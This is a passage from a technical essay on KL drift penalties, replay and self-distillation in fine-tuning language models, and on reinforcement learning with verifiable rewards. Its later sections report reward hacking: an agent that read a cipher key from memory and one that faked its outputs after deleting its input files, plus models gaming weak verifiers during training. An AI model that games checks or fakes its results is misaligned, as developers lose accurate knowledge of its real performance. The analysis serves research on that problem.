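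A penalty is least suitable when the aim is to teach new facts. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B on 400 questions about news events from after the model's original training. Plain SFT raised accuracy from 1.5% to 36.75%. They also tried adding a KL(initial‖policy) penalty with λ set to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. The model learned about as much at 0.1 as with plain SFT, but its accuracy was well below plain SFT at 0.3 and fell further as λ increased. The experiment didn't measure forgetting.

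The blended target doesn't fully explain this loss. Zhu and colleagues tested the models by always taking the most likely next token. For any λ up to 1, the demonstrated token is still the most likely one in the blend, so a model that had reached its target would reproduce every training answer. But training stopped after four passes, and the test questions were worded differently from the training questions. The penalty may have kept the model from learning the facts firmly enough to recall them from a new wording.

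### Comparing the penalty with simpler changes

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, compared a drift penalty with several alternatives. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B separately on synthetic school mathematics (iGSM), medical calculations (MedCalc) and instruction following (IFEval). The penalty was KL(policy‖initial) with λ = 0.2. Each cell in the table shows accuracy on the new task, followed by the average on six general tests of knowledge, arithmetic and programming.

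| Training | Mathematics | Medical calculations | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 18% / 57% | 13% / 57% | 40% / 57% |
| Plain SFT | 100% / 2% | 57% / 3% | 69% / 52% |
| SFT with penalty | 61% / 12% | 36% / 9% | 50% / 52% |
| SFT, learning rate ten times lower | 93% / 50% | 54% / 48% | 45% / 55% |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | 25% / 57% | 22% / 53% | 53% / 54% |
| Moving anchor | 94% / 53% | 56% / 51% | 65% / 54% |

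On mathematics and medical calculations, the penalised model learned less than the model with a lower learning rate. It also lost most of its general abilities, more than the other model lost. On instructions, the lower learning rate preserved slightly more of the general abilities but taught the model much less. Results were similar for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, but there the lower learning rate gave better learning and preserved more general abilities on all three tasks.

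Wang and colleagues attribute the penalty's poor results to a conflict between its gradient and the SFT loss gradient. This is plausible, but the plain SFT run did so much damage that it is a poor starting point for judging a penalty. Training on mathematics reduced the model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 74% to 1%. The team also tried only one value of λ and reported no run that combined the penalty with the lower learning rate. The results are still strong evidence for reducing the learning rate before adding a penalty.

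### Learning rates, early stopping and low-rank updates

A low learning rate acts as an implicit drift penalty because each update moves the policy less. Early stopping does the same by limiting the number of updates. In the example with λ = 0.5, the penalty stops the demonstrated token's probability from rising above 0.67. Plain SFT keeps raising it toward 1, so ending training when it reaches 0.67 gives that token the same probability.

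For a whole dataset, though, early stopping is less precise. Some tokens reach their targets long before others, so there may be no point at which the model has learned enough but forgotten little. When Elcock and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, its score for following instructions had fallen by 7.4 points at the first checkpoint they tested and by 11.8 points at the end. They conclude that stopping early is unlikely to fully prevent the damage. Khan and colleagues' results on early stopping also suggest this.

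Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts training in another way, by freezing the original weights and training small matrices whose product is added to them. This limits the kinds of change training can make to the weights, but not how far the model's outputs can move. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which LoRA caused less forgetting than full training. But LoRA is not enough protection by itself. Li and colleagues used it for every method, and plain SFT still cut the tool-use score of Qwen3-4B-Thinking by more than half.

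### Moving anchors

The moving anchor in Wang and colleagues' trial trains a model towards a series of nearby targets instead of one distant target. The developer first trains an ordinary SFT model and freezes it. A second model starts from the initial weights, and its first target is an average of its own log probabilities and those of the SFT model. The developer trains the second model towards this target for five passes through the data, then recalculates the average using the updated model and repeats the process.

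Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the demonstrated token has a probability of 0.02 under the initial model and 0.99 under the SFT model. With equal weights, its target probabilities in successive rounds are 0.59, 0.92, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. The anchor therefore doesn't hold the probability at 0.67, as a fixed penalty would.

This also makes the method's success harder to explain. After five rounds, a model that fits every target exactly is almost identical to the SFT model on the training text. Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for a version that averages probabilities instead of their logarithms. Small steps towards an anchor, like the small updates in PPO, can add up to a large drift. Yet after training on mathematics, the SFT model scored 2% on the general tests and the anchored model scored 53%. The theory doesn't explain why imitating the SFT model on mathematics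 problems evidently didn't reproduce its failures elsewhere.

In practice, the anchored model still did at least as well on the new task as the one with a lower learning rate in nearly every comparison, and it usually kept a little more general ability. The advantage was larger when Wang and colleagues trained one model on all three tasks in turn. By the end, the model still solved 70% of the mathematics problems with the anchor but only 33% with the lower learning rate, while average scores for general ability were nearly equal at about 52%. The method requires a separate SFT run, and training takes roughly 1.5 to 2 times as long. It also needs tuning, because general ability varied irregularly with the number of rounds and passes.

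### Measuring drift on other prompts

A penalty on the training text conflicts with what the demonstrations teach because it measures drift where the developer wants the model to change. The penalty could instead measure drift on prompts where the model should stay the same. The developer of a nutrition model, for example, could penalise changes in how it replies to greetings or programming questions. The model would then learn how to respond to meal descriptions from the demonstrations alone, while the penalty would keep its replies to greetings close to the initial model's. These two aims can still conflict, but only because the same parameters produce both kinds of reply.

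The choice of prompts for the drift penalty matters most when training causes harm outside the training task. For example, training GPT-4o on insecure code made it hostile in unrelated conversations. A penalty computed on ordinary questions would measure that change directly, which a penalty computed on the code does only indirectly.

Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, work out what the best small update looks like when drift matters only on a separate set of reference prompts. For a small change Δ in the parameters, the average KL(initial‖policy) on those prompts is approximately

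½ Δᵀ F Δ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which records how sensitive the model's outputs on the reference prompts are to each direction of parameter change. If g is the gradient of the new task's loss, plain SFT moves along −g. With limits on both the drift and the size of the update, the best direction is usually

−(F + αI)⁻¹ g

where I is the identity matrix and α depends on the two limits. This direction makes smaller changes to parameters on which the old behaviour depends.

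For example, a model might have two parameters that are equally useful for the new task, so g = (1, 1). The old behaviour is sensitive to the first, with a value of 9 in F, and unaffected by the second. With α = 1, the best update changes the first parameter a tenth as much as the second. Compared with a plain SFT step of the same length, its immediate improvement on the new task is 23% smaller, but it causes 98% less drift on the reference prompts. This reduction would disappear if the old behaviour were equally sensitive to both parameters, because every useful change would then disturb it.

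Jung and colleagues use the formula to choose training examples whose combined effect comes close to the best update, then run ordinary SFT on them without adding this penalty to the loss. In tests that included programming, medical questions and emotional support, they report competitive results on the new task with less drift on the reference behaviour. A developer must specify that behaviour in advance, and the method relies on an approximation that holds only for small updates.

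### Replaying old tasks

Replay, which mixes examples from earlier tasks into the new training data, is a simpler way to preserve behaviour on other prompts. If the responses in those examples come from the model before the new training, replay has the same effect as a drift penalty of KL(old model‖policy) on the old prompts, because the SFT loss equals KL(data‖policy) plus a constant. The proportion of old examples takes the place of λ.

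*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of replay in which Qwen 2.5 7B was trained on eight tasks in turn, including classifying opinions, summarising meetings and completing Python code. Each task had 5,000 training examples. After each task, the model answered prompts from earlier tasks, and the researchers kept its best answers for the next stage. They compared this with replaying the original reference answers and with self-distillation, which trains the model on its own new outputs. Both kinds of replay added only 50 old examples to each stage, so the eighth stage included about seven from each earlier task.

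| Training | Final average score | Average change since learning each task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 55.0 | −13.9 |
| Replay of reference answers | 62.6 | −4.3 |
| Replay of the model's best answers | 65.5 | −2.3 |
| Self-distillation | 61.2 | −1.0 |

Ordinary replay removed more than two-thirds of the forgetting, and replaying the model's own answers removed almost half of what remained. With ten times as many old examples, the average loss fell to 0.65 points. Results for Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B followed the same pattern. Self-distillation caused the least forgetting, but partly because the model learned less. The self-distilled model scored 28 on meeting summaries, compared with 59 for plain SFT.

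The quality of the replayed answers also matters. The model forgot more when the researchers replayed its lowest-scoring answers than when they replayed the reference answers. The low-scoring answers also came from the model, so this result shows that being on-policy isn't enough, although Chen and colleagues take it as evidence that replay works because the answers come from the model's own distribution. One explanation for the extra forgetting is that low-scoring answers are often ones the model rarely gives, so training on them would move it away from its usual behaviour.

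Replay requires prompts that represent what the model should retain. Wang and colleagues exclude it from their comparison because developers who fine-tune someone else's model usually don't have its original training data. Those developers may still be able to write ordinary prompts and collect the initial model's answers. That would protect behaviour the prompts cover, but there is less reason to expect it to protect other behaviour.

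### Demonstrations closer to the model's own outputs

A developer can also reduce drift by changing the demonstrations so that the model has to change less to learn the task. Training on the model's own correct answers does this, but the model can then learn only from problems it sometimes solves. In Wang and colleagues' mathematics trial, this method preserved almost all of the model's general ability but raised accuracy only from 18% to 25%.

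Self-distillation avoids this limit by putting the correct answer in the prompt of one copy of the model, the teacher. Another copy, the student, is prompted without the answer and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. In the original version, SDFT, the student writes its own answer, and the teacher computes next-token probabilities at each step of it. Zhu and colleagues propose a variant, gold-conditioned distillation (GCD), in which both copies compute these probabilities along the demonstrated answer instead.

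The results for Qwen 2.5 3B depend heavily on the task. The general score averages five tests of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and instruction following.

| Training | Tool use: new task | Tool use: general | News: new task | News: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 34.0% | 64.4% | 1.5% | 64.4% |
| Plain SFT | 60.8% | 59.7% | 36.8% | 57.4% |
| SDFT | 55.7% | 61.7% | 10.3% | 59.7% |
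| GCD | 66.3% | 59.7% | 38.0% | 57.9% |

SDFT was a reasonable compromise for tool use, which the model could already do a third of the time. It failed to teach the news because the student's own answers were usually wrong, so the teacher had to assign probabilities at each point in a mistaken answer. GCD taught both tasks slightly better than SFT but forgot almost as much.

GCD's target resembles the blended target of a drift penalty, except that the teacher is given the answer. Zhu and colleagues examined tokens in the tool-use demonstrations where the teacher spread its probability over several wordings. There, the initial model gave the demonstrated token an average probability of 0.10 and the teacher gave it 0.55. The teacher also gave some probability to alternatives such as "mass" for "weight", in amounts that depended on the context. Plain SFT raised the demonstrated token's probability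 to 0.94 and reduced the total for the initial model's five most likely tokens from 0.88 to 0.05. GCD raised the demonstrated token to 0.86 and left those five tokens with 0.10. The small difference in forgetting suggests that preserving alternative wordings in the training text does little to protect unrelated abilities.

### When a penalty is worth its cost

A drift penalty makes most sense when the training data are narrow, the run is long and some existing behaviour must survive, such as refusing harmful requests. A medical company might want a chat model to fill in forms without becoming less truthful elsewhere. It could first try a low learning rate and mix the initial model's good answers to ordinary prompts into the training data. If tests still showed unwanted changes, it could add a drift penalty on the ordinary prompts. A penalty on the forms would have to be strong to protect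 other behaviour, and would then interfere with learning to fill them in.

When outputs must be exact, a penalty on the training text has to be very small. Suppose a form contains a sequence of 20 tokens that the initial model would never write, and the company wants sampling to produce it correctly 90% of the time. Each token then needs a probability of about 0.995. With KL(initial‖policy), λ can be at most roughly 0.005, a tenth of the smallest value that Elcock and colleagues tried. Always choosing the most likely token would allow a larger λ, but Zhu and colleagues' experiment with news questions suggests that a penalty can still interfere with recall.

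An explicit penalty also takes more computation, because the initial model has to run alongside the one being trained. Computing the KL divergence over the full vocabulary takes so much memory that Elcock and colleagues had to cut the number of examples each processor handled at once from four to one. There is little evidence that the penalty is worth the extra computation and memory for teaching new facts. In Zhu and colleagues' trial, a weak penalty on the training text made almost no difference to learning, and stronger ones prevented the model from learning facts it would have learned without them.

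## Reinforcement learning that drops the penalty

In supervised fine-tuning, a drift penalty on the training text tends to hold back learning as well as drift. Developers of reasoning models have reached a similar view of RL, and many now leave the penalty out. Their runs still succeed, which suggests that RL does not inherently need it. However, most of these runs use verifiable rewards, and they may succeed because such rewards are harder to exploit.

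### What a verifiable reward leaves to exploit

*DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University on training models for competition mathematics, gives an output a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known answer and −1 if it doesn't. The team used this rule instead of a reward model because reward models are prone to reward hacking. To make matching reliable, they had a language model rewrite the problems so that every answer is a whole number. If the original answer has the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asks for a + b + c, so (3 + √5)/2 becomes 10.

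Under this rule, no answer scores higher than a correct one, so training can't move the policy from good answers to bad ones that score higher, the way it did in the three-answer example. The rule also works just as well on unfamiliar text, where a reward model would have to extrapolate.

The rule can still accept a wrong output. For example, someone who wrongly derives (2 + √6)/2 also reports 10. A lucky guess passes too, because the rule does not check the reasoning.

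Computer tasks need more elaborate checks. In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to use a computer's command line on about 14,600 generated tasks with five kinds of verifier. The simplest compares the result with an expected text. Another runs the agent's program and a reference program on random inputs and requires identical results. A third tests a security filter, which must block every item in a malicious set and leave every item in a harmless set unchanged. Each verifier checks only part of what the task requires, so a program with faults in the other parts can still pass.

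### Recipes with and without the penalty

*DAPO* removes the KL term on the grounds that RLHF aims to adjust a model without moving it far, whereas learning to reason at length changes the model's distribution a great deal. That is a good reason to expect the penalty to hinder training, but the results are better evidence that training is safe without it. Qwen2.5-32B went from almost 0% to 50% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. However, the experiments don't measure the effect of removing the penalty. The paper credits the rise from 30% with standard GRPO to 50% with the full method to five other changes, such as a different treatment of overlong outputs. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training models to produce very long outputs, follows *DAPO* in dropping the term.

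The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) says the model's developers removed the KL term from the reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". That stage covers mathematics, science, programming and tool use. A judge model or an automatic evaluation marks each output as pass or fail. The judge model's reward is binary but still learned, so this recipe doesn't rely on exact checks alone.

A KL term does return at the end of GLM-5's training. Optimising for several objectives in turn can erode skills from earlier stages, so the developers add a final stage to recover them. The policy generates outputs, and in place of a reward each token receives

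log( teacher's probability / policy's probability )

where the teacher is the final checkpoint of an earlier stage. Summed over an output and averaged over the policy's own outputs, this equals −KL(policy‖teacher). The last stage therefore consists of a KL penalty without any reward, which pulls the policy towards models that already have the skills the developers want to keep.

Lambert reports that Moonshot AI's recipes for its Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. *TMAX*, which he co-authored, also sets the KL coefficient to zero. He says the team found that a small KL term made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out. He gives no figures for either effect.

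The *TMAX* runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. Ivison and colleagues made them more stable by computing the model's output layer at higher numerical precision, sampling 32 outputs per prompt instead of 8, and making the agents' isolated test environments more reliable. With less noise from those environments, a run that would have collapsed at 300 steps could train smoothly to 1,000. None of these changes corrects an exploit in the reward, so the KL term was probably dampening instability that had other causes, which the team could fix directly.

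Training without the penalty raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench Lite, a test of command-line tasks, from 49.4% to 65.6%. Its score on AIME problems, with a terminal available, rose from 72.2% to 93.3%. Neither result shows forgetting, but mathematics and programming are close to what the model was practising. In Ackermann and colleagues' test with fixed rules, the penalty lowered a small model's accuracy, which also counts against using it.

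*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) still penalises divergence from the base model in RL with verifiable rewards, to prevent a collapse in diversity. One option is KL(initial‖policy), which penalises lost behaviour more heavily than the usual RLHF order, KL(policy‖initial). Another is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the mean of each model's KL divergence from the average of the two. It can never exceed 0.69 nats. If the base model solves a problem equally often by two correct methods and training eliminates one of them, this divergence is 0.22 nats. Since both methods are correct, the penalty here is meant to preserve variety, not to stop the policy from exploiting the verifier.

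### Staying close to the model that wrote the samples

Recipes without a drift penalty still limit how far the policy can move from the sampler, which is the copy of the model that generated the current batch. The policy gradient assumes that outputs come from the current policy, but in practice this is only approximately true. *DAPO* makes 16 updates on each batch, so the policy has changed by the last one. In the *TMAX* runs, the sampler keeps generating during training and can be up to four steps behind. The sampler and the trainer also run on different software, which can give slightly different probabilities even when the weights are identical.

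*DAPO* limits the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability when the batch began. Raising a token above 1.28 times its old probability does not improve the objective further, and neither does lowering it below 0.8 times. The usual upper limit is 1.2, which lets a token with a probability of 0.01 rise only to 0.012 in one batch. The team found that this held back rare tokens and left some prompts with nearly identical outputs, so they raised the limit to 1.28.

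*GLM-5* uses the same two limits and also ignores a token during training if the training software and the sampling software give it probabilities that differ by more than a factor of 2. Ivison and colleagues instead use a method called DPPO, which ignores a token when the difference between the two probabilities is more than 0.1. The two rules treat rare tokens very differently. If the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.00001 and the trainer gives it 0.00003, the ratio is 3 but the difference is only 0.00002, so the rule in *GLM-5* would discard the token and DPPO would keep it.

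Lambert argues that models with long tool-using tasks now fail mainly because they drift from the sampler, not from the initial model. In the *TMAX* experiments, instability increased once an agent took more than 10 turns and was absent below five turns. GLM-5 was an extreme case. The model selects which earlier tokens to attend to, and some fast implementations of that selection gave different results on repeated runs. With these implementations, performance fell drastically after a few RL steps. A slower but repeatable implementation solved the problem. A penalty for distance from the initial model would not have removed this mismatch, because it can arise even between two copies of the same weights.

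Limits relative to the sampler reset with every batch, so small steps can add up, as they can under PPO. The table shows this for a token with an initial probability of 0.01, assuming that each batch raises that probability by the full 28% that *DAPO* allows. It treats all other tokens as a single alternative.

| Batches | Probability | KL from the previous version | KL from the initial model |
|---|---|---|---|
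| 1 | 0.013 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.0010 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.118 | 0.0037 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 0.519 | 0.026 | 1.70 |

After 16 batches, the policy is 65 times as far from the initial model as from its own previous version. A token whose probability began at one in a million would pass 0.5 after 54 batches, and the *TMAX* runs lasted 500 steps. Real training rarely pushes a token the same way every time, so actual drift is usually much slower. Lambert shows an unpenalised run of OLMo 2 7B in which the verifiable reward rose over about a million outputs, while the KL divergence from the initial model rose and then fluctuated. He considers this healthy. But nothing in the objective would have stopped the divergence from growing if doing so had kept raising the reward.

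### Verifiers also make mistakes

Ivison and colleagues had a language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, check the tasks they had built for faults. It flagged 76.4% for verifiers too weak to confirm that the agent had finished the task, and another 10.9% because the agent could find the answer or the tests in its working environment. It found no fault in only 7.7%. They then had the same model repair most of the faulty tasks, discarded the rest, and compared training on the original and repaired sets.

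| 9-billion-parameter model | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 49.4% | 20.5% |
| RL with the original verifiers | 59.8% | 27.3% |
| RL with the repaired verifiers | 65.6% | 29.6% |

The model improved a lot even with the original verifiers, so a verifier that can be fooled doesn't necessarily ruin training. Repairs added another 5.8 points on the first test and 2.3 on the second, though the second gain is within the margin of error. Ivison and colleagues think the repaired tasks gave the model fewer chances to use shortcuts, but they didn't measure how often it used them during training.

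A brief check of the finished model found two clear attempts to game a task. In one, the agent was supposed to break a cipher but read the secret key from the program's memory. In its written reasoning, it called this cheating, then justified it by saying the task didn't forbid it. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process, replaced them with placeholder files and wrote the expected results by hand. Both attempts scored zero. They occurred during evaluation, so they don't show that training rewarded such behaviour.

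Other researchers have observed models learning to game tests during training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes an experiment by Helff and colleagues in which models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. The verifier checked only whether an answer labelled those examples correctly. Models trained with RL often passed by listing each example's label instead of giving a rule.

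Moya and colleagues then measured the effect in a task they designed to be easy to exploit. A small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying it always passed. The team first trained the model with SFT on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% false passes (wrong answers that the verifier accepts) and 40% failures. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of answers to test prompts passed, but 2.2% were correct.

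This is over-optimisation with a binary reward. It happened even though a false pass never scored higher than a correct answer, so capping the reward doesn't remove the danger.

### Why the more common kind of pass can take over

A verifier that gives every passing output the same reward doesn't favour valid passes over false ones, but training can still change their proportions. Moya and colleagues work this out for a policy with one adjustable number for each of three responses: a valid pass, a false pass and a failure. Under ordinary RL,

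rate of change of log( false / valid ) = (1 − pass rate) × (false − valid)

where "false" and "valid" stand for the probabilities of those passes. Whichever kind of pass starts ahead therefore pulls further ahead, just as a common wording of a correct answer crowds out a rare one.

With a KL penalty, the best policy instead multiplies the initial probability of every passing output by the same factor, e^(1/β), so false passes keep their initial share of all passes. The table applies both results to a policy that passes 30% of the time before training. At each stage, it compares an unpenalised policy with the best penalised policy that has the same pass rate. Matching the pass rates requires a β of about 0.51 for the 75% rows and 0.18 for the 99% rows.

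| Before training | Pass rate reached | Valid / false, no penalty | Valid / false, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% valid, 10% false | 75% | 58% / 17% | 50% / 25% |
| 20% valid, 10% false | 99% | 92% / 7% | 66% / 33% |
| 10% valid, 20% false | 75% | 17% / 58% | 25% / 50% |
| 10% valid, 20% false | 99% | 7% / 92% | 33% / 66% |

The penalty preserves the initial model's proportions of valid and false passes, so whether it helps depends on which kind starts ahead. When valid passes start ahead, the penalty does harm because it keeps false passes at 33%, whereas training without it would have cut them to 7%. When false passes start ahead, it helps by keeping valid passes at 33% instead of letting them fall to 7%.

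A neural network's outputs share parameters, so an update that makes correct answers more likely can raise the probability of false passes even more. Moya and colleagues call this leakage and show that it can increase the share of false passes even when valid ones are more common at the start.

### What a KL penalty can guarantee

Moya and colleagues also prove a general limit on how much a KL penalty allows the false-pass rate to change. If training starts at the reference model and follows the exact gradient of the penalised objective, then

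KL(policy‖initial) ≤ (1 − initial pass rate) / β

change in false-pass rate ≤ √(KL/2)

The second line is Pinsker's inequality, which we used earlier to link drift to forgetting. With an initial pass rate of 30% and β = 10, the divergence can't exceed 0.07 nats and the false-pass rate can't change by more than 19 percentage points. With β = 0.1, the divergence could reach 7 nats, and the bound no longer limits the change in the false-pass rate.

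Guaranteeing that the false-pass rate moves by no more than 5 points prevents almost all the learning. The divergence must stay below 0.005 nats, which requires a β of 140. The best policy at that setting passes 30.15% of the time, up from 30%.

The bound also applies equally to increases and decreases, since the penalty contains no information about which passes are false. Other penalties have the same limitation. Suppose half the programs that pass a set of tests are faulty, and compare this with a second case in which those programs are sound and the other half are faulty. The prompts, outputs, test results and updates would be identical in both cases, so any penalty calculated from them would push the policy the same way. If that push made faulty programs rarer in the first case, it would make sound programs rarer in the second. Moya and colleagues prove that no method using only the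 training record, including KL penalties and gradient regularisation, can guarantee fewer false passes without losing valid ones, however long the record grows.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible pattern of errors, but a penalty can still help with a particular pattern. A penalty helped with Ackermann and colleagues' weak grader, probably because the initial model rarely produced the exploits. But in the digit task, false passes made up 30% of the SFT examples, so a policy that stayed close to the SFT model would keep producing them. The theory also assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct output and doesn't change during training.

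The missing information has to come from outside the verifier. Moya and colleagues audited passing answers in the digit task by comparing them with the full solution, and added a correction that lowered the probability of the false passes they found. They designed the correction not to change how fast the overall pass rate grew, so that valid passes would replace false ones. When they audited every passing answer, 97.2% of test answers were correct, compared with 2.2% under GRPO alone. Auditing a random quarter of the passing answers gave 95.2%. Correct answers are easy to recognise in this task, but auditing a large program could take an expert hours.

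### Harder tasks and longer runs

Training on difficult problems makes RL more likely to reinforce false passes. If the policy can't yet solve a problem, the only output that scores above the others may be a wrong one that the verifier accepts. Standard GRPO gives such an output a large weight because it divides each score's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. In a group of 32, each pass has a weight of about 1 when half the outputs pass, but a lone pass has a weight of more than 5. *DAPO* and *TMAX* also skip prompts on which every sampled output scores the same, which saves computation but concentrates training on problems the policy hasn't mastered.

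The length of the run matters because correctness can rise before it falls. In the invented case that starts with 10% valid and 20% false passes, valid passes rise to 17% by the time the pass rate reaches 75%, then fall to 7%, below their starting level, when nearly everything passes. A developer who stopped at the peak would see a modest improvement.

Moya and colleagues found similar patterns in simulations where a policy chose responses represented by numbers. When false passes initially made up 10% of all passes, correctness rose throughout the recorded run. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 50%, it fell from the start. The pass rate rose in all three cases.

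For a short run on mathematics problems with exact answers, a developer can therefore reasonably omit the penalty and focus on keeping the policy close to its sampler. A long run on programming tasks with incomplete tests is riskier, because wrong programs can pass. A penalty may slow the growth of these false passes, particularly if they are rare in the initial model, but it also slows legitimate learning, whereas stronger tests address the cause. The developer also needs to check a sample of passing programs against tests not used in the reward, because the pass rate can rise whether the programs are getting better or worse.
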